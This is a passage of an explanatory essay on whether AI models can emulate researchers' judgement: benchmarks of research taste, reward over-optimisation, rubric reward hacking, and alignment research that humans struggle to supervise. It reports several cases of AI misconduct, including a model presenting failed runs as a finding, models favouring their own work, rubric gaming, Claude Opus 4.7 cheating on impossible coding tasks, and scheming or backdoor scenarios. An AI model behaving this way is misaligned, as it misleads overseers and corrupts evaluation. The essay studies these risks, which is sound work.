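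When the team hid the question, the accuracy of five leading models on the 18 pairs rose by an average of 17 percentage points. The gain is only about three pairs per model, but it is consistent with what the models wrote. In the scalable oversight example, a model with this bias would pick the plain debate experiment because it answers the company's question.

Novelty may explain some of the remaining errors. The team asked the same five models which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable and more novel. The models' importance ratings correlated with their own verdicts at 0.56 to 0.83, but with the researchers' verdicts at no more than 0.23. Their novelty ratings correlated with the researchers' verdicts at 0.36 to 0.51, but hardly at all with their own. So the models could apparently recognise something the researchers valued, but gave it little or no weight.

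This resembles earlier findings by Goldberg and Dawes. Picking the proposal a model rates as more novel might match the researchers' choices more often than the model's overall verdict, and this baseline would be easy to test.

### Giving models a researcher's past verdicts

The prompt told each model to predict the verdict of one researcher, identified only by a code such as R1. Without examples of R1's judgements, a model could only guess what a typical safety researcher would think. Baig and colleagues also asked the models for their own opinion, which made no consistent difference. Fable 5 scored 60% either way, while Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62% and Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 52% to 46%.

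The team then added examples to the prompt, using the researchers' scores, rankings and comments on proposals for 30 of the questions, and tested the models on pairs from the other 15. They repeated this with different splits until they had covered every pair. The table shows accuracy in per cent for five models.

| Model | Neither | Rubric only | Examples only | Rubric and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
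| Claude Fable 5 | 46 | 60 | 54 | 59 |
| Kimi K3 | 58 | 59 | 65 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40 | 55 | 49 | 53 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46 | 51 | 35 | 41 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46 | 48 | 53 | 54 |

All five models did better with the rubric than with nothing. Lin and colleagues found that stated criteria didn't help, but they never put the criteria in a prompt. Examples helped two of the models and hurt the Claude models. Kimi K3 scored 66%, higher than any model scored on the main test.

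Baig and colleagues still chose the rubric-only version for the main benchmark because they thought the models were overfitting to the examples. In one justification, a model described R1 as a cautious scorer who marks down proposals that depend on synthetic data and saves high scores for concrete security measurements. It then checked which of the two new proposals had more of these features. The team instead wanted the model to think about whether a project was feasible and would help make advanced AI go well.

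This isn't obviously a mistake for an emulator of R1, though. If R1 really does distrust synthetic data, the emulator should too. The danger is the same as with the emulator that relied on budgets. If R1 gave low scores to two debate proposals because both repeated published work, a model might conclude that R1 dislikes debate. It might then reject the proposal about questions on which debate misleads people, even though R1 would have liked its novelty.

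The pairs where most of the other researchers disagreed with the one being predicted are the best test of whether a model has learned an individual's taste, but *TASTE* has only 16 of them. Using only the rubric, Fable 5 and Kimi K3 each got nine right (56%), but the sample is too small to show anything.

### Objections to the comparison

After the benchmark came out, one reader objected that it seemed unfair to conclude that models do worse than people, because the researchers had discussed their verdicts and the models had not. Before discussion, the researchers agreed with one another barely more often than chance. One of the benchmark's creators replied that a good reasoning model should have a more efficient way to use its thinking time than imitating a conversation between two people. He also granted that it might be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers after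 a discussion. He had left out this qualification because each verdict took two people less than an hour.

That reply is reasonable for Fable 5, which improved with more reasoning, but most of the other models did not improve. Whether a debate between several models would help them is still an open question.

Another reader thought that both the researchers and the models had too few resources. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and the models used few tokens (the word fragments they read and write) and couldn't search the web. Searching probably matters because the rubric penalises proposals that repeat well-known published work, and 9% of the researchers' disagreements arose because one of them didn't know about earlier work.

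An informal trial also shows the limits of quick human review. In December 2025, the team secretly entered two AI-written proposals in a real selection round for the fellowship, and nobody noticed. One ranked last and the other 37th out of 74. The team attributes the better result partly to reviewers' limited time and partly to the models' ability.

A more basic problem is that nobody knows which proposals in *TASTE* are better, because nobody has carried them out. For lack of a better measure, Baig and colleagues score models by their agreement with researchers. They acknowledge that the ten researchers may not represent the field and that some of them rated proposals outside their speciality. A model with better judgement than the researchers would lose points wherever it correctly disagreed with them.

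The way the team chose the proposals may also have made the test harder for models. Opus 4.6 graded the first drafts and kept those it rated highest, which removed many of the differences that a similar model would detect. This may partly explain why Opus 4.6 itself scored only 45%.

Some readers also worried that a company could use the benchmark to improve its models' research taste in general, including for building more powerful AI. The creator doubted that progress on one benchmark of this kind would carry over to others, since models would probably be much stronger already if it did. But he accepted that the risk would grow as people built more such benchmarks.

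No *TASTE* scores for models released since August seem to be public. *TasteVal*, which tests a different skill, reported in October 2026 that a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, designed experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of at least two human experts on each task (95% range 1.15 to 4.37). In that test, a model sees the results of each experiment before choosing the next, so it can correct a bad choice, whereas a model judging a proposal gets no such feedback.

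### Predicting the experiments in published papers

In July 2026, researchers tried a test that needs no human raters. They showed seven models only the main finding of each of four recent AI safety papers. The models proposed up to 64 follow-up experiments per paper, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether any matched an experiment in the paper.

| Topic of the paper | Hidden experiments | Found by at least one model | Best model's average |
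|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model on a description of its intended values | 8 | 8 | 6.5 |
| Whether models notice text inserted into their own answers | 12 | 10 | 8.8 |
| Alignment during pretraining, the first stage of training | 9 | 7 | 5.2 |
| Misbehaviour that only certain cues bring out | 7 | 2 | 2.0 |

The results varied more between papers than between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, did at least as well as Fable 5 on all four papers. On the last paper, the models found the two obvious extensions but missed the other five. All five concerned *inoculation prompting*, a technique that tries to contain bad behaviour by asking for it openly during training. When the researchers showed three of the models one of the five, those models still proposed the closest remaining experiment in only about a quarter of runs.

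Connecting the two subjects may take a well-read researcher, or the prompt may not have been worded to elicit it. Some of the models' other proposals were sensible. One was to reverse the training data, so that harmless topics became the dangerous ones, to see whether the effect depended on the particular cue. This counted as a miss because the experiment wasn't in the paper. *IdeaTaste* has the same limitation, and it found a similar split on a much larger scale, with AI agents choosing much the same broad directions as human research communities but falling far behind in their concrete approaches.

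In the July study, the researchers wrongly reported that two models, Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, had memorised the pretraining paper, and left them out of the total for that paper. A reader pointed out that Haiku 4.5 came out in October 2025, two months before the paper did. The researchers had asked each model whether it recognised the text, and weaker models may say yes regardless. They admitted the error and then asked the models to guess each paper's authors from its title. No model named any of the pretraining paper's six authors.

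The reader thought a better check would be to ask a model what it remembers about a paper's contents, and compare its answers with guesses from a model too old to have seen the paper. He doubted that the models had memorised any of the four papers, so he didn't think the mistake undermined the main results. He was more concerned about the small number of papers and whether the prompts had brought out the models' full ability. The researchers' conclusions about individual models are therefore weaker than their finding that some papers are much harder to predict than others.

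### Choosing the next step in a project

Researchers also use judgement to decide what to try next during a project. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test based on sessions from January to March 2026, in which the company's researchers worked with its Claude models on open-ended problems. The team picked 129 moments when the researcher took an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. They showed models only the work up to that point and asked them to suggest a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the suggested step or the researcher's was better.

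Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, did so 64% of the time. These figures overstate the models' ability relative to the researcher's, because the team selected moments when the researcher had chosen poorly. Anthropic says the comparison was not like-for-like, and uses the test to track progress between models. At another 127 moments, when the researcher's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

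The second set also tested whether the judge was biased towards other Claude models. A judge that always favoured them would have picked their suggestions in this set too, so the low figure rules out an extreme bias but not a moderate one. The judge was also given the outcome of the researcher's choice, but had to predict the outcome of the model's suggestion, which nobody had tried.

### Models that prefer their own work

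Evidence from outside Anthropic suggests that bias of this kind is a real risk. Epoch AI has been testing models on its own staff's tasks, such as planning research projects, and grading the output by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models in the October 2026 round met 65% of the criteria on average. The models did worse on tasks that involved judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a length limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer, and then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

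The following month, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six newer models met the employee standard. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people.

Earlier research found that models rate their own writing above that of other models. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) cautions that this may partly reflect real differences in quality. That explanation doesn't fit the Epoch result, where the human work was better by Epoch's standards. Epoch's staff might still favour work in their own house style, but a funder's experts would have house styles too.

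*TASTE* can't detect this bias, because Opus 4.6 wrote both proposals in every pair. A funder's emulator would have to compare human proposals with AI-written ones, including some written by the model the emulator runs on. Before relying on it, the funder could give it pairs in which the expert preferred the human proposal and count how often it picks the AI-written one.

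## Using a copied judgement to train other models

When an emulator ranks proposals for an expert, the people who wrote them don't know its weaknesses. If it overrates proposals with long lists of control experiments, a few of these will rank too high, and the expert will spot them when she reads the top ones. The same weakness does more harm when a developer uses the emulator as a proxy reward model, as Tong and colleagues did with their judge of citations. If long lists of controls raise the score, the model in training will soon put one in every proposal, and nobody reads most of those proposals.

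*Over-optimisation* means training a model against a proxy past the point where the expert's score starts to fall, even though the proxy's score keeps rising. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An emulator used in training has to be accurate on whatever the model produces to get high scores, which may look nothing like the work the expert judged.

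### Picking the best of many

Part of the problem appears even without training. Suppose a model writes 10 proposals and the developer keeps the one with the highest emulator score. Suppose also that the emulator's and the expert's scores each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.7. The expert's score for a proposal is then, on average, 0.7 times the emulator's. The highest of 10 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, so the winner's emulator score averages 1.54 while its expert score averages only 0.7 × 1.54 ≈ 1.08.

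| Proposals in the batch | Emulator's score for its pick | Expert's score for the same proposal | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.08 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.76 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.27 | 0.97 |

The emulator overestimates the quality of its pick, and more so in larger batches, but the expert still gains from a larger batch. The emulator's pick from 1,000 proposals is about as good as the one she would choose after reading 50 or so herself.

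Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derived a general version of this result for a proxy score that equals the true score plus independent normal noise. Any rise in the proxy score then brings a proportional rise in the true score, so harder selection always helps. In their experiments, they used a large reward model in place of a human, to avoid paying for human judgements, and trained smaller proxies on 90,000 of its choices between pairs of answers. When they optimised against a proxy, however, the true score rose, peaked and then fell.

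They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any the proxy had learned from. If longer answers were usually better in its training data, a proxy may keep giving higher scores to longer answers, well past the point where length helps. An emulator of a research judge could make the same mistake with control experiments. If researchers who planned five controls were usually careful, and no proposal in its training data had forty, it could score a proposal with forty too highly.

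Rare but enormous errors are another danger. Suppose that one proposal in 1,000 contains a phrase that adds 10 to the emulator's score but has nothing to do with quality. A batch of 10 will almost never include one, but a batch of 1,000 will include at least one 63% of the time, and the winner is then little better than an average proposal. More generally, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if a proxy's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme errors are not very rare, choosing only outputs with extremely high scores can bring no improvement over choosing at random. The reward models they examined seemed to have light tails, but their proof that light-tailed errors are harmless also assumes that errors are unrelated to quality, and they doubt that this holds in practice.

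Some errors also point in a consistent direction. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models an AI judge's score as the sum of true quality, noise, and biases towards things like long answers, flattery and claims that the answer is correct. A developer can average out the noise by grading each answer several times, but the biases remain, and a model trained on the scores can learn to exploit them.

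### Refreshing the copy during training

If the proxy fails on new kinds of answer, a developer can keep correcting it as those answers appear. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested this for tasks where an expert can judge each answer well but has time for only a few. Their basic loop has four steps:

1. Train the model against the proxy until the expert's scores for its answers start to fall.
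2. Stop, and collect the expert's written feedback on fresh answers from the current model.
3. Update the proxy using the feedback.
4. Resume training against the updated proxy.

The "expert" in this study was a stronger AI model, not a person. Claude Opus 4.1 supervised Qwen3-8B, a small open model, as it learned to write 1,000-word short stories. Claude Opus 4.5 supervised Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, on a task much closer to research judgement. Haiku read a proposal for an alignment project and wrote a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment that one person could finish in about a week. The roughly 360 proposals came from two training programmes for alignment researchers. In both tasks, the expert wrote a long critique before giving a score from 0 to 100. The proxy was based on the same model as the one being trained, so it was also much weaker than the expert.

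Ye and Benton measured success by the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (score reached − starting score) / (best score − starting score)

All three scores come from the expert. The best score came from training directly on the order of 100,000 of the expert's own scores. Direct training added 39 points for stories and 18 for experiment plans, so a PGR of 35% is a gain of about 14 points for stories and 6 for experiment plans. The researchers stopped direct training by hand when the answers became too alike, so a PGR of 100% is a practical benchmark, not a true maximum.

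The experiments compared several ways of passing the expert's judgement to the proxy. The savings in the table are relative to the number of expert judgements that direct training needed.

| How the proxy learned from the expert | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Experiment plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's grading instructions only | 8% | 39% |
| Rubrics based on the expert's critiques | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer judgements | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
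| The same graded examples in every prompt | little effect | little effect |
| Different graded examples for each task | about 35%, with about 5,000 judgements | no improvement |
| Fine-tuning on full written reasoning, most data | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |
| Fine-tuning on full written reasoning, least data | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on scores alone | over-optimised within 200 training steps of every update | not tested |

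Rubrics helped with stories, but nearly all the gain came before the first update. For experiment plans, they did no better than giving Haiku only the expert's grading instructions. The prompting methods used most of the expert judgements to choose between prompts and check for over-optimisation, so very few were used to teach the proxy.

Fine-tuning on the expert's full reasoning worked much better, but it needed thousands of critiques. With only a small number, the Qwen proxy agreed with the expert less than it had before fine-tuning. Fresh feedback also mattered. When the researchers restarted Qwen's training, proxies from the second and third rounds of feedback closed the whole gap. The first-round proxy, which had only seen critiques of the untrained model's stories, did not.

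The proxy trained on scores alone had as much data as the best fine-tuned one. Each update brought it back into agreement with the expert, but the agreement collapsed again within a few hundred steps. A proxy trained on the critiques without the scores did as well as one trained on both, and each recovered about 80% of the gap. The Qwen judge trained on the LMCA ratings also learned from numbers alone, but no model was learning to write critiques that the judge would overrate.

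Ye and Benton acknowledge that using an AI as the expert is a simplification. Their success with written feedback may be the result least likely to carry over to human experts. Opus's score follows directly from text it has just written, so a proxy that learns to produce similar text learns much of what it needs to reproduce the score. A human expert's critique may leave out the tacit part of her judgement or give reasons that she made up afterwards, as Lin and colleagues suspected of their nine experts. She would also tire, and her criteria might drift over several thousand critiques. In the experiment-plan task, the expert and the proxy were both Anthropic models, which may also have made the expert easier to copy.

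The study also can't show that the plans got better by a researcher's standards. In Baig and colleagues' benchmark, the later Claude Opus 4.6 did no better than chance at predicting which proposals researchers would choose. Grading experiment plans is a different task, but an 18-point gain on Opus's scale could still be much smaller, or absent, on a particular researcher's. The study covered only two tasks, with one or two runs of each method.

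### Rubrics as rewards

Most of Ye and Benton's rubrics covered a whole type of task, but it is more common to give every question its own rubric. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model read a reference answer to each question and write 7 to 20 criteria, labelled essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. One medical question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severely acidic blood. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the safe dose for the first four hours is about 150. The rubric labels stating the safe dose as essential and mentioning that the patient's condition is severe as optional.

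During training, an AI judge checks each answer against the criteria. The reward is

r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

where c_j is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and w_j is the criterion's weight (1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important and 0.3 for optional). Alternatively, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single rating, which worked slightly better overall.

Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model several times, varying the rubric that a judge used to score its answers, and tested it on 1,000 health conversations. It scored 23.9% when the judge had no rubric, 32.0% with rubrics that a model wrote without reference answers, 34.8% with rubrics written by people, and 35.9% with rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers. The expert's knowledge therefore helped, but supplying it through reference answers worked about as well as having people write the rubrics.

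*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* applies the method to research planning. Its rubrics came from published papers, with ten criteria for each research goal, and the grader was a copy of the model from before training. Machine-learning experts preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time. They thought the plans were more thorough and met the stated requirements better, but preferred them in only 44% of comparisons on clarity and 36% on feasibility. During training, the grader's marks for cost and effort kept rising while a stronger AI grader's marks for them fell.

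*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found that rubric training can make answers worse overall. It compared a model's medical answers before and after training. Three leading AI judges who used the rubrics preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubrics, the same judges preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

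This happened even though the training judge applied the criteria fairly accurately. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. It is much easier to list what a good answer should include than every way an answer could be bloated, misleading or wrong.

Adding up the criteria makes this worse, because a model can offset one serious failure with many small successes. Suppose a rubric for experiment plans has ten equally weighted criteria, one of which is that the experiment would measure honesty and not just how often the model admits to lying. A plan that measures the wrong thing but meets the other nine criteria gets 0.9. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a real case in which a trained model replied to "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters and failed both criteria that physicians had written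 for that question. One was that the advice to get medical help shouldn't be buried in a long text.

In that study, the researchers grouped related criteria so that an answer earned credit for a group only if it met all of them. They also gave each group a condition that cancelled the credit, such as delaying urgent care. Ordinary rubric training had lowered the model's score on the physicians' criteria from 54.1 to 26.0. Training with the new rubrics gave a score of 36.8, which recovers over a third of the loss but is still below the untrained model's score.

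A simpler fix is to ignore a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick works every time. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubric Dropout* that this raised a model's late-training score on science questions from 50.4% to about 57%. Even with this fix, the score fell by more than 16 points from its peak.

### Catching over-optimisation with a human expert

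The standard test is to have a better judge score the model's answers at regular intervals and to compare its scores with those of the judge used in training. Yang and colleagues did this every 20 training steps with a stronger AI judge. On medical questions, both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's kept climbing to 72%. A constant difference in harshness could explain a gap between the scores, but not one score falling while the other rises.

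To use a human expert as the better judge, a team would save copies of the model at intervals and have each copy answer tasks it did not see in training. The expert would score these answers mixed with some from earlier copies, without knowing which are newer. If her scores fall while the emulator's rise, the team goes back to the last copy saved before her scores fell. This test can't detect answers that fool both her and the emulator, because her scores would rise too.

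When Ye and Benton trained against prompted proxies, they ran a check every 50 steps, using 100 expert judgements each time. The table converts their numbers into hours of a person's time, at 10 or 45 minutes per answer. The researchers in Baig and colleagues' study spent roughly 10 minutes on a short proposal, and the co-scientist study allowed 45 minutes for a detailed comparison of two research plans.

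| What the expert judges | Answers | At 10 minutes each | At 45 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check for over-optimisation | 100 | 17 hours | 75 hours |
| Eight checks, for a run of 400 steps | 800 | 133 hours | 600 hours |
| First batch for the cheapest fine-tuned proxy | 3,000 | 500 hours | 2,250 hours |
| Each later update of that proxy | 1,500 | 250 hours | 1,125 hours |
| Direct training on the expert's scores | 100,000 | 16,700 hours | 75,000 hours |

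One expert spending 45 minutes on each answer would need more than a working year to judge the first batch alone. Cutting the time to ten minutes would still leave about twice as many judgements to make as there are critiques in the whole LMCA dataset, and the expert would have to write a critique each time, not just give a number. Checks take less time, but if the expert compares only 100 pairs of old and new answers, the share of new answers she prefers has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so a model that is getting slightly worse could easily seem unchanged.

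More judgements also bring diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved a limit on how much a model can gain from M comparisons between pairs of answers:

gain ≤ σ √(2 log(1 + 2pM))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the answers' true quality, and p is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given task. If p is 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit only from 3.9σ to 5.4σ. A formula of this form closely fitted the gains in experiments where a large AI model supplied the comparisons. The calculation assumes that each answer's quality is independent of the others', and a written critique carries more information than a simple preference, so an expert who explains her verdicts may exceed this limit.

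A team can save an expert's time by using automatic warnings to decide when to ask her. In the co-scientist study, the stronger AI grader's scores stopped following the training grader's at about step 120, so the team chose the model from step 100 and only then asked 25 experts for 225 hours of work. But a panel of AI graders agreed only modestly with the experts (a Cohen's kappa of 0.30), so such a warning could miss a decline that the expert would notice.

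Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to tell roughly when training stops improving a model, without using another judge. They put the rubric in the trained model's prompt, collected its answers, and measured how likely the model was to write the same answers without seeing the rubric. This likelihood rises as the model absorbs the rubric's criteria. In all four of their main runs, it peaked within 100 steps of when a panel of strong AI judges gave the model its highest score. When the training judge was weak, its own score didn't show this peak, because it kept rising almost to the end of training.

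A team with 50 expert hours could save copies of the model often and use these signals to estimate where the peak was. The expert could then score 100 answers from each of three copies around the peak, which would take all 50 hours at ten minutes an answer.

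## Hard problems, where the expert's own judgement is unreliable

Every check on a proxy reward model ends with the expert, because her scores count as correct. On some problems her scores may be wrong, and a more faithful copy of her would then do more harm. The worry takes the form of a short argument:

1. A perfect emulator gives the verdicts its expert would give, so it is no more accurate than she is.
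2. On some problems, experts make systematic errors.
3. So on those problems, a perfect emulator makes the same errors, confidently and on a scale that no expert could match.

Copying one expert widely also removes the protection that comes from different experts making different mistakes. Suppose five funders each rely on a different expert, and each expert has a 30% chance of dismissing a good but unfashionable line of work. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five dismiss it is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%, so at least one funder will almost certainly support it. If all five use an emulator of the same expert, the chance rises to 30%.

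### Random error and shared error

A copy can be more accurate than its expert because, as Goldberg's formulas showed, it can drop the random part of her error. It keeps her *bias*, the part that is in the same direction every time.

Averaging many people's verdicts has the same effect. If every verdict has the same bias b, plus an independent random error with standard deviation s, the average of n verdicts is typically wrong by

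√(b² + s²/n).

As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the first does not change. Suppose reviewers score proposals out of 100 with a random error of 12 points, and all overrate proposals from famous universities by 10 points. They compare one such proposal with one from elsewhere that is really 5 points better.

| Verdicts averaged | Typical error in the famous university's score | Chance of preferring the worse proposal |
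|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.6 | 62% |
| 4 | 11.7 | 72% |
| 25 | 10.3 | 93% |
| 100 | 10.1 | 99.8% |

The choice between proposals gets worse even though the scores get more accurate. A single reviewer picks the better proposal 38% of the time by luck, but an emulator that had perfectly learned the reviewers' settled view would never pick it. Nobody would notice this from the agreement rate, because the reviewers' averages would agree almost perfectly.

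### When intuition deserves trust

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman long studied errors in intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein, also a psychologist, long studied people with good intuitions, such as commanders of firefighting crews. They expected to disagree about when to trust an expert, but found that they mostly agreed. Their paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) gives two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular, so that cues a person could learn to notice are reliably linked to particular outcomes, and the person must have long practice in that environment with quick, clear feedback.

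Nurses in one neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions. They could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests showed it, although at first they couldn't say how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and found the cues they were using, a few of which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Long-term political forecasting fails the first condition. Highly educated experts were no better at it than untrained newspaper readers, and Kahneman and Klein say this is because large historical developments are too complex to forecast.

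They also warn that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to her accuracy. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt sure of his predictions. Statistics from the training school showed that they were nearly worthless, but he still felt sure of them. In Baig and colleagues' study, confident verdicts matched other researchers' more often after discussion. That is evidence of agreement, but the researchers could have confidently agreed on wrong verdicts.

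Kahneman and Klein cite a review that sorted professions by whether experience had produced real skill. Test pilots, livestock judges and mathematicians were among the skilled, while clinical psychologists and college admissions officers were among those who performed poorly. Goldberg's and Dawes's best-known successes therefore came from jobs where the experts were weak. Formulas in such jobs are also often wrong, but less often than the people.

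Many professionals are skilled at some parts of their job and not at others, which Kahneman and Klein call *fractionated expertise*. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking accounts receivable but much weaker at noticing signs of fraud. Research seems to be similar. The table roughly applies the two conditions to what a researcher has to judge.

| What the researcher judges | Regular enough to learn? | Feedback |
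|---|---|---|
| Whether an experiment's code and controls are sound | Yes | Days, usually clear |
| Whether an experiment will give the expected result | Often | Weeks or months, usually clear |
| Whether reviewers will accept a paper | Partly | Months, clear, but only about reviewers' opinions |
| Whether a line of work will turn out to be important | Weakly | Years, and ambiguous |
| Whether a safety method will work on a far more capable AI | Unknown | Possibly only after harm |

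An emulator that copies an expert's ability to spot bad controls is copying something she has probably learned well. She has had much less feedback on her sense of which research directions matter most, though she may feel just as sure of it.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe a physician in the early twentieth century who often had a hunch that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue and didn't wash his hands between patients, so he made his hunches come true by infecting them. A funder can have a milder version of this problem. The projects she backs get money, staff and prestige, so they tend to do better than they otherwise would. The ones she rejects may never happen, so she doesn't find out which would have worked.

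### Whether grant reviewers predict results

The largest test of expert scores against later results covers more than 130,000 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded between 1980 and 2008. Researchers linked the grants' review scores to the papers, citations and patents that followed. Grants that scored one standard deviation worse, about ten places on a scale of 100, had 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer papers and 14% fewer patents. The researchers adjusted for differences in the applicants' publications, past grants, careers and institutions, and in the year and the committee. The reviewers had apparently noticed something in the proposals that the applicants' CVs didn't show.

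Funders mostly need to choose between strong proposals, though, and the scores were much less useful for that. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) re-analysed the 102,740 grants that scored in the top 20%, roughly the range that still gets funded. The scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations. If you drew one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited one would have the better score about 54% of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 17% led to no citations.

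Both findings can be true, because citation counts vary widely between grants. The median grant in the larger sample received 116 citations and the mean was 291, with a standard deviation of 574. A 15% difference is easy to see across 130,000 grants, but it barely helps predict which of any two grants will be cited more. A perfect emulator of an NIH panel would start from the same 54%, and could improve on it only by removing the panel's noise.

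Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could identify the top 20% of proposals, and the agency could then fund within that group by lottery or according to its priorities. This may be too pessimistic about reviewers, since citations are a noisy measure of what a health funder wants, and reviewers may have been better at predicting outcomes that nobody measured. The data also can't show whether reviewers were right to reject the unfunded proposals.

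### Work that reviewers approve and shouldn't

Bowkis and colleagues consider a harder case than noisy reviewers. They call a fuzzy task *hard to supervise* when human judgement of it is systematically flawed. Many fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, anyone can check whether a photo contains a bus, even though nobody can fully specify what a bus looks like. Deciding what a set of experiments implies about the safety of a future AI is much harder to check, and so is steering a body of research, which includes deciding whether a direction is worth pursuing. On such tasks, a perfect emulator of a typical human judge would, by definition, make the same systematic errors.

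In their scenario, a company uses AI agents to help decide whether its next model is safe. The result is an estimate of the probability that the model isn't *scheming*, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden objective. They assume that the agents doing the research aren't scheming themselves. Even so, they think the company could get a convincing estimate that is badly wrong.

On hard problems, human approval does not show that work is correct. Developers train agents on human feedback, which rewards work that looks right to reviewers, so the errors that survive training are the ones reviewers don't catch. This is a form of over-optimisation against the reviewer. Some errors may also be unlike anything a person would make. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested for scheming. A human researcher is unlikely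 to do that, so a reviewer may not think to look for it.

Scientists have often shared mistaken beliefs for a long time. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the ether, although they had little evidence for it. Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 eventually ended this belief. Bowkis and colleagues argue that science progresses mainly through such corrections rather than through the good judgement of individual scientists. An alignment team may not get to correct its mistakes in time, since the company might release a dangerous model before anyone finds them.

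Pieces of evidence that look separate can also share an error. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a model isn't scheming, but all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model is as likely to be scheming as not, and each of ten tests always passes a safe model and passes a scheming one half the time. If the tests are independent, a scheming model has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten, so a model that passes them all has about a 0.1% chance of scheming. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the shared theory is false, and that if it is, every test passes every model. A model that passes all ten then has about a 17% chance of scheming.

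AI agents will probably make this worse, because copies of one model have the same weights. If a company had 1,000 copies of an emulator assess the same evidence, it would get 1,000 verdicts with the same bias. This is the case in the bottom row of the reviewers' table, except that the company might mistake the agreement for strong confirmation.

Bowkis and colleagues offer an argument and some examples, but they don't measure how much alignment research is hard to supervise in their sense. Their examples of current failures include Claude Opus 4.7, which by default tried to cheat on 45% of a set of impossible coding tasks. People caught those attempts, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are relatively easy to catch today. Human researchers also make errors that their colleagues miss, so the case against automation depends on AI errors being harder to spot. That seems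 plausible for agents trained on reviewers' approval, but nobody has shown how large the difference is.

### Whether judging is easier than producing

The most common reply is that a judge doesn't have to be as good as the people whose work she judges. Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, defended this view in 2022 in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. Most people can tell which of two phones is better, though almost none of them could build one. Football fans can see who is winning even if they couldn't play at that level themselves. Most computer scientists believe that many problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find.

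His example from research is the NeurIPS conference. A paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and 12 to review (four reviews of three hours each), yet the two committees agreed on 77% of their decisions to accept or reject. He also reports that they agreed on 94% of decisions about which papers to pick for special presentation. But a committee that rejected every paper would also have agreed with the other on about 77%, and the 94% probably comes mostly from papers that neither committee picked, since only three papers were on both lists.

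Leike also argues, without relying on NeurIPS, that if alignment research is no easier to evaluate than to produce, a person who solves the problem won't be able to convince anyone else, so human research has the same problem. Anyone who thinks people can make progress on alignment therefore already accepts that people can recognise some good work.

He accepts several exceptions. It is easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a scribble is yours, and easier to encrypt a message than to break the encryption. Leike repeats both examples in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. He also thinks work designed to deceive a reviewer may be much harder to evaluate. A malicious AI could plant a hidden weakness in a model just by controlling the random numbers used to train it, and a reviewer who doesn't know this is possible would miss it.

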